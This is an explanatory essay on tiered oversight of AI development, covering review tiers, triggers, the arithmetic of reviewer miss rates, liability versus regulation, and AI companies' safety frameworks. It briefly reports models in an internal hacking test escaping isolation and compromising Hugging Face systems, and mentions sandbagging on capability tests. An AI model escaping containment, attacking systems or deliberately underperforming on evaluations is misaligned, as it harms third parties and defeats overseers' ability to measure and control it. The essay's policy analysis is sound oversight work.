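# Tiered review of high-risk AI development: when outside approval should replace internal documentation

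## What tiered review is and how its parts fit together

Tiered review is a way of overseeing risky work in which a developer or a government sorts AI projects into tiers, and every project in a tier gets the same depth of review. Most projects go into a light tier, where the developer records the risks and safeguards and carries on. A few go into stricter tiers, and in the strictest, work may not proceed until someone outside the developer approves it. Medical device regulators and university ethics boards have sorted projects this way for decades, while AI developers and lawmakers are still working out their versions.

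The main reason not to review everything equally is that there is too much to review and too few reviewers. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, describe models inside AI companies as changing quickly, through short-lived variants and experimental alterations. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimate that the specialised organisations that supply independent reviewers have a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. If every variant went to these staff, either development would halt or they would start approving variants without checking them properly. A light review of everything would be feasible, but it would give a model that can break into a hospital's network no more scrutiny than a trivial change.

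Tiered review reserves strict scrutiny for the projects judged riskier, so it needs a sorting step, which can go wrong. A dangerous project placed in the light tier gets only a light review, however good the strict one is. The miss rate, the share of hazardous projects that a review lets through, therefore depends on the sorting as well as on the reviewers.

### The ladder of review

| Step | Who writes | Who checks | Who can stop the work |
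|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documentation | The project team | Nobody has to | The team and its managers |
| Internal approval | The project team | A person or committee inside the developer | That person or committee |
| External assessment | The developer; the assessors add their own report | Outside testers or auditors | Only the developer |
| External approval | The developer | An outside body, which may draw on assessors | The outside body |

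At the lowest tier, a team can go ahead without separate approval once it has written down the risks and what it has done about them.

Internal approval means that someone other than the project's advocates decides whether it goes ahead. Under OpenAI's safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the leadership decides whether to accept them, and a board committee oversees the decision. This is a real check, but everyone involved answers to the same company. Brundage and colleagues argue that self-checking tends to fall short because developers cannot fully foresee the outside risks of what they build, and because commercial deadlines put pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early.

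External assessors may measure something, such as whether a model can write working attack code, or verify a claim, such as the developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. Brundage and colleagues use the word "audit" only for rigorous measurement and verification based on deep access to confidential information, and they define four levels of assurance for audits. An audit at the lowest level typically takes a few weeks, and the auditors accept most of the company's statements without checking them. An audit at the highest level would run continuously and aim to detect deliberate deception. The top two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026. Some assessors now work inside the developer, which is called embedded assessment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot with four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire,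 METR and Transluce) in a secure on-site environment.

The four levels measure how much the auditor gets to know, not whether the developer needs the auditor's approval. An auditor at the third level could examine any system, process or decision in the company and would still finish by writing a report. The developer usually controls the terms as well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, argues in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments complement internal processes without replacing them, and that developers bring assessors in at the times and depths they expect to be most useful.

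If outside reviewers are late or unconvinced, a project that needs their approval waits, while one that needs only their assessment continues unless the developer chooses to stop it. To work well, a strict tier needs both the power to stop a project and knowledge of that project. A regulator with a week and little documentation can block a project it barely understands, while an embedded assessor may understand the project very well but have no say over it.

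### Three gates, and why release is too late for some harms

A gate is a point at which work must stop until it passes a review. In AI development, the three obvious places for a gate are training, internal deployment (when the developer's own staff start using the model in their work) and public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, similarly divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review each time before the model moves to the next stage. These gates count as internal approval on the ladder above, because the company's own advisory group may check the decisions and a board committee oversees them.

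Release is the gate that outsiders notice, and the evidence is best there because the model is finished and people have used it. But by then the model may have been in use inside the company for a long time, and some models are never released. Delaney and colleagues recount that OpenAI used and tested GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking ability, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Internal models often have access to source code, training infrastructure and security controls, and staff sometimes use versions without the public version's safety filters.

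Outsiders see very little of this period. Stix and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. Some laws now touch on it, but they haven't fixed the lack of visibility. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often fix problems with a public product once people can see them. The public can't see problems that arise in internal use.

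In July 2026, AI models caused harm before release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts how the company's models, during an internal test of hacking ability, got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reported that the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A release gate would therefore never have applied to it. Even a gate before internal deployment would have come too late, since the model was still in testing.

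Early gates have a limit because reviewers have no model to test before training starts. They have to guess from the plan, the isolation of the computers, the monitoring, and how earlier models behaved. One answer is to repeat the review during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before *continuing* any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

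Safety problems can also emerge after a model passes a gate. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reported that OpenAI paused internal use of one model after staff saw behaviour that the company's earlier tests had missed.

### What moves a project to a stricter tier

A trigger is a fact or test result that moves a project up a tier. Five kinds matter most.

Computing power is the easiest trigger to administer. A developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it begins, so this trigger can work at the training gate, before there is a model to test. But computing power is only a proxy for danger, and a less reliable one than it used to be. Brundage and colleagues note that early rules counted the computing power used in a model's initial training, but the power used for later reinforcement learning and for running the model has since grown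 in importance. A small model trained on hazardous biological data could also fall below the threshold.

Measured capability is much closer to what people worry about. The rule-maker sets a capability threshold in advance, which is the level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards or review become compulsory. The developer then tests the model against it. But the developer cannot run the test until the model exists, and the result depends on the testers' skill. Some models may also deliberately underperform, which is known as sandbagging. A specialised model can score poorly on general benchmarks and still be dangerous in its own field.

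A criterion based on intended use can bring an otherwise unremarkable model under review because someone wants to put it in charge of something important, such as a power grid. The criterion works poorly for general-purpose models, because nobody can list all their uses in advance. It also normally relies on a statement of intended use written by the developer.

A change to an approved system is a trigger because approval covers only the system as it was when approved. Deciding which changes count is difficult. Delaney and colleagues propose a rule for when a developer must give regulators a new risk report, and the same rule would work for approval. Adding one tool, fixing a bug or rewriting the model's standing instructions does not count by itself. Removing safety features counts if it leaves the system riskier than anything the developer has released. If a change seriously undermines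 the existing safety case, the developer has 14 days to supply a comprehensive update. Small changes can together make a system much riskier even if none of them counts individually, so the proposal also includes a quarterly report.

The last trigger, an incident, is evidence of what a system has done, while the other triggers rely on predictions. But an incident can trigger review only after it has happened, and only if somebody notices and reports it.

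These triggers differ in whether anyone outside the developer can check them. An auditor with access to the hardware records can check a computing figure. The developer usually judges whether a change is "significant" or whether a test result counts as crossing a threshold, and the arrangement is self-classification when that judgement decides the tier.

Events in August 2026 show the difference. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that the company's coming model Astra might reach its top threshold for hacking ability. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reported that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path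 to Astra* concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold. The Hugging Face incident involved another company's systems, so that company had its own means of checking what happened, but the finding about Astra was OpenAI's own reading of evidence it had gathered. OpenAI did adopt stricter safeguards because of that finding, so self-classification can work, but outsiders have little way of telling when it hasn't.

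Whether outsiders can check a trigger depends on their access as well as on the trigger itself. A capability result can be checked if an outside laboratory runs the test with proper access, while a computing figure can't be checked if nobody may see the records. Still, the triggers that outsiders can check most easily tend to be crude, covering harmless projects and missing some dangerous ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest that technically knowledgeable regulators could grant quick exemptions, which would help with the harmless projects but not with dangerous ones that never set off the trigger.

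### One model on the ladder

Heron is a hypothetical model that its developer sells to the public under a scheme with all four steps. In March the engineers fix a bug and reword Heron's standing instructions. No trigger applies, so they write a one-page note and ship the update that afternoon.

By June there are forty such notes. A quarterly comparison with the last reviewed version shows that Heron has gained a web browser, a long-term memory and the ability to run code. Each of the forty changes seemed minor, but together they set off the change trigger, so a committee inside the developer has to approve the result. The committee approves it on condition that the code runs in isolation.

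In autumn the developer plans Heron 2, with ten times the computing power. The plan alone puts it over the scheme's computing line, so outside assessors examine the plan before training begins. They report two weaknesses in the isolation of the training computers. The developer fixes one, decides that the other can wait, and starts the run. It may do so because assessment does not require the assessors' approval.

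Halfway through, an outside laboratory runs a scheduled test. Heron 2 finds unknown flaws in well-protected software and writes working attacks without help. That crosses the scheme's capability threshold, so training stops at the last saved version. The developer now needs an outside body's consent to resume. The body reads the safety case, the test logs and the assessors' report, and withholds consent until the developer fixes the second weakness. Training can then continue. Internal deployment and release each need a separate decision.

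If the developer had instead run the test itself, with less effort, and Heron 2 had scored just below the threshold, the model would have stayed in the assessment tier. Its second weakness would have gone unrepaired, and the outside body would never have reviewed the model.

The paperwork grew at every step. For the March update, the developer's note was enough to let the work proceed. For Heron 2, the developer wrote a far longer document, which served as an application that the outside body could turn down. Outside approval replaces documentation only as the step that decides whether work proceeds. The developer still has to write the record, because the outside body needs it to make a decision and investigators will want it if anything goes wrong later. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers include the strongest arguments against their own safety conclusions, which matters more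 when the reader can refuse approval. The Frontier Model Forum warns that documents describe the system as its designers intended it, which may differ from the system actually running. An outside body that only reads the file is approving the intended design, so it also needs someone to test the model.

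## What theory says about adding a second review

An outside body can stop a hazardous project only if the project reaches it and its reviewers recognise the hazard. Suppose internal review misses N hazardous projects, the trigger sends a share s of them to outside review, and the outside reviewers catch a share c of those they receive. The outside reviewers then catch Nsc projects, and N(1 − sc) still get through.

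Take 1,000 projects, 20 of them hazardous. Internal review catches 12 and misses 8, a miss rate of 40%. What happens to those 8 depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | s | c | Hazards that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review only | 0 | n/a | 8 |
| Outsiders review what an independent trigger sends them | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Outsiders review everything, with less time for each project | 1 | 0.3 | 5.6 |
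| Outsiders review what the project teams refer to them | 0.3 | 0.5 | 6.8 |

With an independent trigger, six of the eight missed hazards reach the outside reviewers, who catch three. If outsiders review every project, all eight hazards reach them, but they have so little time for each project that they catch 2.4 on average. Under self-classification, the team that overlooked the hazard also judges whether the trigger applies. It refers only 30% of the hazards it missed, and the outside reviewers still catch half of those they receive, which is just over one.

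Tiering beats uniform outside review only when sc exceeds the lower catch rate outsiders would manage if they reviewed everything. In the example, that rate is 0.3 across all 1,000 projects. Since c is 0.5 in the strict tier, the trigger has to pick up more than 60% of the missed hazards for tiering to do better.

The value of s is easy to overestimate because it covers only the hazards that internal review missed. Suppose a trigger flags all 12 hazards that the team had already caught and 2 of the 8 it missed. The trigger has flagged 14 of the 20 hazards, but s is only 0.25, and seven hazards get through. Self-classification is prone to this error because a team can refer a danger it knows about, as OpenAI did with Astra, but has no reason to refer one it hasn't noticed.

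A wider trigger raises s, the share of hazards sent to review, but lowers c, the share of those that reviewers catch, because the same reviewers have more to read. Widening the trigger helps only if the product sc rises. If c starts at 0.5, raising s from 0.75 to 0.9 helps only if c stays above about 0.42. Hiring better reviewers also has a limit. With s at 0.75, even perfect reviewers would miss a quarter of the hazards because they would never see them.

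### Why a second reviewer misses the same hazards

The catch rate c applies to hazards that the first review missed, which tend to be harder to detect. A reviewer who catches 60% of all hazards may therefore catch a much smaller share of these.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a formula for the chance that two reviewers both miss a given hazard. If each reviewer misses a share p of hazards, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, that chance is p² + ρp(1 − p). Dividing by p gives the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses. Subtracting that share from 1 gives the share that the second reviewer catches, c = (1 − p)(1 − ρ).

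In the example, p is 0.4. If the outsiders are as good as the internal team and the two teams' mistakes are unrelated, c is 0.6. A correlation of 0.5 between their mistakes halves c to 0.3, and with the trigger at 0.75, about 6.2 hazards get through. At a correlation of 1, the second review catches nothing that the first missed.

Shared data is one reason a second review can miss what the first missed. Outsiders who read only the developer's test logs can't find a failure that the logs leave out. Tamper-proof logs help against dishonesty, but an authentic record can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that examined its own register of web addresses and found 74 readings that stopped at exactly the instrument's size limit. Each reading may have covered only part of what was at the address, and no signature or timestamp would have revealed that.

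Shared methods also weaken a second review. If both reviewers run the same benchmark, a model that the benchmark underrates will pass both reviews. The problem is worse when an auditor uses an AI model for some of the checking, because that model may belong to the same family as the one under review. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a measure from reliability engineering, the beta factor, which is the share of a reviewer's misses that have a common cause with the other party's misses. They assume a beta factor of 0.9 for an auditor from the same model family and 0.46 for one from a different vendor. With an overall miss rate of 10%, the same-family auditor catches about 10% of the faults that the audited system missed, and the different-vendor auditor catches about 51%.

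Incentives matter after detection because a review helps only if the reviewer reports what it finds. In the same model, an internal team reports what it finds 60% of the time, an outside firm paid by the developer 90%, and an auditor appointed by a regulator always. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose these figures themselves, so the results illustrate their reasoning and don't measure how often real auditors stay silent. The results still suggest that moving a review outside the company does little good if the reviewer has the same blind spots. An outside firm that uses the developer's own model family surfaces 8.9% of missed faults in its worst category, compared with 51.6% for an internal team with unrelated tools and tamper-proof records.

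Measurements support the general worry. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine AI models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. All nine were wrong together on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, n reviewers with correlation ρ carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

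If outside reviewers' errors overlapped with the internal team's to that degree, c in the running example would be about 0.37, and 5.8 hazards would get through. But judging sentences is very different from auditing a dangerous model, and human annotators did better on Kohli's measure, with scores between 4.0 and 5.8. AI checkers' errors don't always overlap so heavily either. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports correlations between 0.2 and 0.54 among systems that looked for planted errors in scientific papers, and the systems found visibly different errors. But *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports no clear gain in independence from switching to an auditor from another model family. An overseer would have to measure the overlap, because a checker's vendor is a poor guide to it.

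Two reviewers can also fail together even when they share nothing. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately by different people would fail independently. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the 27 versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee explained that this can happen without any shared code because some inputs are harder than others, and everyone tends to fail on the hard ones. A new kind of AI hazard could likewise be hard for any reviewer, internal or external.

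Even so, a second review can help. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton, who found that multiple versions can still improve reliability when their failures are correlated. This is consistent with the formula, in which c falls to zero only when the correlation reaches 1 or the reviewers miss everything.

### Random checks of the light tier

A tiered scheme normally produces plenty of information about projects in its strict tier but almost none about those in its light tier. If a hazardous project doesn't set off the trigger for outside review, no outsider examines it, and the hazard goes unnoticed until something goes wrong. An overseer can fix this by selecting some lightly reviewed projects at random and giving them the full outside review. The developer must not choose the projects or know in advance which ones will be selected.

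Suppose the trigger sends 100 of the 1,000 projects to outside review, these projects contain six of the eight hazards the team missed, and the team has fixed the 12 it caught. The light tier then holds 900 projects with two hidden hazards. To estimate the number of hidden hazards, the overseer divides the hazards found in the sample by the number of projects checked, multiplies by 900, and divides by the checks' catch rate. The last step corrects for hazards in the sample that the checks miss.

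The team caught 12 hazards. The outsiders found three more in the strict tier, which at a catch rate c of 0.5 implies that internal review missed six there. If the random checks suggest it missed another two in the light tier, its miss rate is eight out of 20, and the strict tier's share of the missed hazards, s, is six out of eight. The overseer can estimate c separately by planting projects with known hazards among the submissions and counting how many the reviewers find.

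But real hazards may be rare. If the overseer checks 40 of the 900 light projects, the chance that the sample includes either hidden hazard is about 9%. The checks will most likely all come back clean, which would prove very little. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) works through the same arithmetic for 40 re-checked decisions about software defects. With no disagreement in 40, the true rate could still be as high as about 7% at the 95% confidence level. Among 900 projects, a 7% rate would mean more than 60 hazards. The overseer would need about 300 clean checks to lower that limit to 1%, or nine projects, and about 600 if each check caught only half of the hazards.

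Small samples are much better at exposing a trigger that has failed badly. If a tenth of light-tier projects were hazardous, and each check had a 50% chance of catching a hazardous project, 40 checks would find at least one 87% of the time. An overseer can also get more from the same effort by checking projects just below the threshold more often, provided it corrects for this when calculating the overall rate.

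Correlated errors also weaken random checks. If the checkers share the internal team's blind spots, they will pass hazardous projects, and a larger sample won't help. *We Fixed the Scorer First* used a second AI model as its re-checker, so it treats the re-checker's perfect agreement as weaker than verification.

For the worst harms, sampling may never be enough. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that testing can't establish the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs, and that assuming separate versions fail independently doesn't solve the problem. An AI overseer who wants to know whether one light-tier project in 100,000 could cause a catastrophe is in a similar position.

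### Two signatures or one

The arithmetic so far counts only the hazards that get through, but extra reviewers also stop safe projects. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines how the arrangement of decision-makers affects both errors. It compares a hierarchy, in which a project needs everyone's approval, with a polyarchy, in which any one decision-maker can approve it.

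Assume that each of two reviewers approves 90% of safe projects and 40% of hazardous ones, and that their errors are independent. Applied to the 980 safe and 20 hazardous projects in the example, the two arrangements come out like this:

| Who must approve | Safe projects wrongly held | Hazardous projects let through |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 98 | 8 |
| Both reviewers (hierarchy) | 186 | 3.2 |
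| Either reviewer (polyarchy) | 10 | 12.8 |

Requiring both signatures prevents about five hazardous approvals and holds up 88 more safe projects. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the hazards are, how much the safe projects are worth, and how common each kind is. A hierarchy suits a group of projects with many serious hazards, but it would mostly delay routine software updates. A tiered system uses each arrangement where it fits, as long as the trigger sorts the projects properly.

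Outside approval on top of internal approval is a hierarchy, so the argument applies fairly directly to a single developer. It applies less well to the industry, which is a polyarchy because a rival can go ahead with a dangerous project similar to one that another company turned down. Suppose five developers consider the same hazardous project, each with a two-stage review that approves it 16% of the time. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58%. The same thing can happen inside a company if a team may keep resubmitting a refused project, or take it to a different committee, until someone approves it. A strict review process therefore needs a rule about resubmission, and it should preferably cover competitors too.

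The comparison also includes only yes-or-no decisions. Reviewers of AI projects can approve a project on conditions, as Heron's committee did when it required the code to run in isolation. A condition can make a hazardous project safe without stopping it, so outside approval may block fewer good projects than the table indicates.

### Why liability may not be enough

One objection to all this review is that courts could instead hold developers liable afterwards. If developers had to pay for the harm they caused, they would have a reason to take care, and they know more about their projects than any outside body does. Internal documentation, backed by the threat of a lawsuit, might then be enough.

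In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that matter in choosing between liability and regulation. The case for liability is stronger when private parties know more about the risk than the authorities do, while the case for regulation is stronger when injurers couldn't pay for the full harm or might escape a lawsuit. The fourth factor is the cost of running each system, which often favours liability because courts have to act only after harm occurs, while regulators have to check everyone.

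His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts this into a formula. A firm spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If the accident would do harm h, the socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)h. But a firm with assets y and a probability q of being sued will minimise x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), because it can't lose more than it owns. A developer with assets of $20 billion and an even chance of being sued over a $100 billion harm will therefore take only as much care as if the harm were $10 billion and a lawsuit were certain.

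Regulation has a different weakness in Shavell's model. The regulator can't see how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard to suit the average. The most dangerous firms then take too little care and the least dangerous take too much. Tiered review can be seen as a partial remedy. If a trigger sorts projects by danger even roughly, the projects within each tier are more alike and a common standard fits them better. The model supports this indirectly, since regulation performs better relative to liability when firms' potential harms are more similar.

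Shavell also found that liability and regulation usually work best in combination. The regulator can set a lower minimum standard than it would without liability, because the prospect of paying damages pushes the riskier firms to exceed it. But liability alone is best if firms always face a lawsuit when they cause harm and can always pay, and it adds nothing to regulation if firms' assets or the chance of a lawsuit are low enough.

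For AI, this suggests relying on documentation and liability for harms that a developer could pay for and victims could trace, such as those from a faulty customer-service model. It suggests requiring approval in advance for harms that are too large or too diffuse, such as an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help. Documentation can also improve victims' chances of winning a suit, because a written record can make it easier to show what the developer knew. The theoretical model doesn't include this effect.

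The argument about knowledge is weaker. In Shavell's basic model, firms know exactly how much harm they might do, but AI developers often don't, especially before training. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation, argues that the harms of AI are so hard to foresee that liability is unlikely to make developers take proper account of them. Shavell also extended the model to firms that misjudge their risk. In that version, regulation helps if the regulator knows something the firms don't. An AI regulator with no better information than the developer would be basing its requirements on a guess. This is another reason an approving body needs assessors with real access.

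Mandatory insurance is an option between lawsuits and approval. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses requiring firms to insure against harms they couldn't pay for. An insurer that prices the risk properly charges the firm for expected losses in advance, which gives the firm a reason to reduce them. But the insurer has to judge how dangerous the model is, and it has the same access problem as any other outside reviewer.

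### When a second checker makes the first one careless

The formula N(1 − sc) treats N as fixed, but people may behave differently once they know that someone else will check their work. The political scientist Scott Sagan raised this problem after the attacks of September 2001, when American officials wanted to post more guards at nuclear sites. He warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could leave the sites less secure.

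He gave three reasons, which Ghaffarzadegan later tested in a simulation in *How a System Backfires* (2008). The first is common-mode error, where a single fault defeats the entire system. A second aircraft engine provides a backup, but it could also catch fire and bring the plane down. Among guards, the equivalent is an insider who works for the attackers. The second reason is social shirking, where people take less care because they expect others to do the job. The third is overcompensation, where people who feel better protected take bigger risks.

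In the running example, sc is 0.375 with an independent trigger, so outside review lets through 62.5% of the hazards that internal review misses. If internal reviewers shirk and miss more than 12.8 hazards instead of 8, the two reviews together miss more than internal review did alone. Under self-classification, sc is 0.15 and the break-even point drops to 9.4. A weaker second review is therefore more likely to backfire, because less shirking is enough to cancel its benefit.

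How much people really shirk is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on what one assumes. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, pointed out that Sagan's model starts with a guard who is 75% effective and subtracts 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness each time another joins. With six guards, nobody does anything. Bunn changed one detail, multiplying each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 instead, and the collapse disappeared:

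| Number of guards | Effectiveness if each addition subtracts 15 points | Effectiveness if each addition multiplies by 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Adding a second checker helps under both assumptions. In the pessimistic model, redundancy hurts only when several people can each leave the work to the others. For AI review, this is a reason to worry more about a long chain of committees, auditors and agencies than about one outside body with a clear job.

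Ghaffarzadegan's simulation partly supported Sagan. In it, common-mode error could make security decline as the guard force grew. Shirking wasted effort and worsened that decline. Overcompensation didn't cause a decline by itself, but it left the system more exposed to common-mode error. The simulation started from Sagan's hypotheses, so it tests whether they could produce the effect but doesn't measure how large the effect is at real sites.

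Common-mode error applies quite well to AI. Every outsider with access to a model's weights, the files that contain what it has learned, is another person who could leak or steal them. Shirking is harder to apply, because guards stand watch together and share the blame, while an outside approver reviews a project after the internal team has finished and can send it back. A refusal delays and embarrasses the team, which gives it a reason to be more careful. Bunn also points out that guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, and that reinforcements can make them more willing to stay. Similarly, a safety team that commercial managers usually overrule might argue harder if it knew that an outside body would read its objections.

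Bunn suggested measuring the effect in mock attacks. The equivalent for AI would be to plant hazardous projects in internal review before and after outside approval begins, and see whether the internal team's catch rate changes. Experimenters have begun running related tests with second checkers, though a laboratory can't easily reproduce the pressures inside a company.

### A decision rule

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, weighed bad approvals against bad refusals, and the gains from fuller evaluation against its cost. The same approach gives a rule for deciding which projects need outside approval. Require it for a class of projects when

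h × c × L > R + D + (1 − h) × f × B

Here h is the chance that a project in the class contains a hazard that internal review missed, c is the chance that outside reviewers catch it, and L is the harm if it gets through. R is the cost of the outside review, D is the cost of the delay, f is the chance that the outside reviewers wrongly hold a safe project, and B is the cost of such a hold.

For the 100 projects that the trigger sends outside, h is 0.06 and c is 0.5, so each review has a 3% chance of preventing the harm. Suppose a review costs $200,000, the delay costs $300,000, and the outsiders wrongly hold one safe project in ten, at a cost of $2 million each time. The expected cost is then $688,000 per project, and approval is worth requiring if the harm would exceed about $23 million. In the light tier, only two projects in 900 contain a missed hazard, so at the same costs the harm would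 have to exceed about $630 million. The dollar figures are invented, but the gap between the two thresholds comes mainly from how well the trigger sorts projects. If it sorts them badly, the gap narrows and the argument for treating the tiers differently weakens.

A similar comparison applies to the choice between external approval and external assessment. Outside assessors may find the same hazards, and if the developer voluntarily fixes them with probability a, the power to stop the work adds only h × c × (1 − a) × L. If an assessment can run alongside the work without delaying it, this added benefit has to cover the delay and wrongful holds that approval causes, which come to $488,000 in the example. If the developer fixes half of what assessors find, as Heron's did, approval is worth the extra cost for harms above about $33 million. If it fixes 90%, the figure is about $163 million. A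 developer with a good record of acting on outside findings therefore has a reasonable case for assessment rather than approval in the middle tiers.

The rule depends on several assumptions, and some are doubtful for frontier AI. It assumes that the overseer knows h, but random checks give only a rough upper limit when hazards are rare. It also assumes that refusing a project prevents the harm, which is false if a competitor builds the same thing. If outside review makes internal reviewers careless, the expected harm from their extra misses counts against it. So does a longer queue, since each project sent outside leaves the outside reviewers less time for the rest. D can include harm to the public as well as lost revenue, for instance when a security fix has to wait for approval.

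L is the hardest to estimate. For a harm that could kill millions of people, the expected value depends almost entirely on a small probability that nobody can measure, and two reasonable people's estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred. The rule can't settle that disagreement. It is more useful for moderate harms, which have some record of losses, and for showing how large a catastrophe someone must consider possible before a given review is worth its cost.

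## What AI companies' own rules require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish their own safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities the company looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. All three frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds to determine which models need stricter review. Under each framework, people inside the company decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether work on it may continue.

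### Three frameworks compared

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, by which OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing danger considerably worse, for example by helping a novice produce a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it creates an unprecedented danger, for example by helping an expert develop a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones.

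A model that reaches OpenAI's High threshold needs strong security during development, and it needs safeguards against severe harm before deployment. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs those safeguards during development as well, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses numbered AI Safety Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Under the May 2025 version, a model moved from level 2 to level 3 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy required a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective computing power (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) or after six months' worth of smaller improvements. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. *All the lab's AI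 safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, adds that high-risk cases went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors.

Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026. The new one introduced regular risk reports, which outside experts review in some circumstances. It also dropped the company's promise to pause, whatever its competitors did, if its safeguards fell short.

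The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets Critical Capability Levels for dangers such as hacking, weapons and harmful manipulation. The company runs early-warning tests with an alert threshold, to give it time to prepare before a model reaches a critical level. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes the next step, in which internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan. Once a model reaches a critical level, the company reviews a safety case before release. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, it also reviews a safety case before large-scale internal use.

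| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers | High and Critical | AI Safety Levels | Critical Capability Levels |
| What starts a full assessment | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover | Four times the effective computing power, or six months of improvements | Early-warning tests |
| Who may approve further work | Company leadership, on the advice of a safety group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal councils |
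| Must an outsider consent? | No | No | No |

The companies do use outsiders, but mostly at their own discretion. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the three companies' policies stated an intention to explore oversight by third parties or boards, which left the companies free to decide against it. OpenAI's framework goes a little further by providing for outside testing, but only if OpenAI judges that a deployment warrants it, and then only "when available and feasible". OpenAI therefore also decides whether suitable testers exist.

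### How OpenAI decides which tier a model is in

OpenAI's framework covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address. That includes frontier models meant for release, powerful agents that only staff will use, and major changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights. The Safety Advisory Group, the panel of senior staff that recommends safeguards, decides unclear cases.

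A covered model then undergoes automated tests. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report. The advisory group considers the scores but isn't bound by them. It can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory work with outside experts.

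If the model has crossed a threshold, the staff write a Safeguards Report on how it could cause severe harm, how well the planned protections work and what risk remains. The advisory group may recommend deployment, ask for more tests or call for stronger protections. It aims to deal with the risk while disrupting the company's plans as little as possible. The leadership then makes the final decision.

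Leaving room for judgement makes sense because test scores can be misleadingly high or low. OpenAI treats any single measurement as a minimum, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model. But room for judgement also lets the company explain away a worrying score, and an outsider who sees only the conclusion can't tell whether it has done so.

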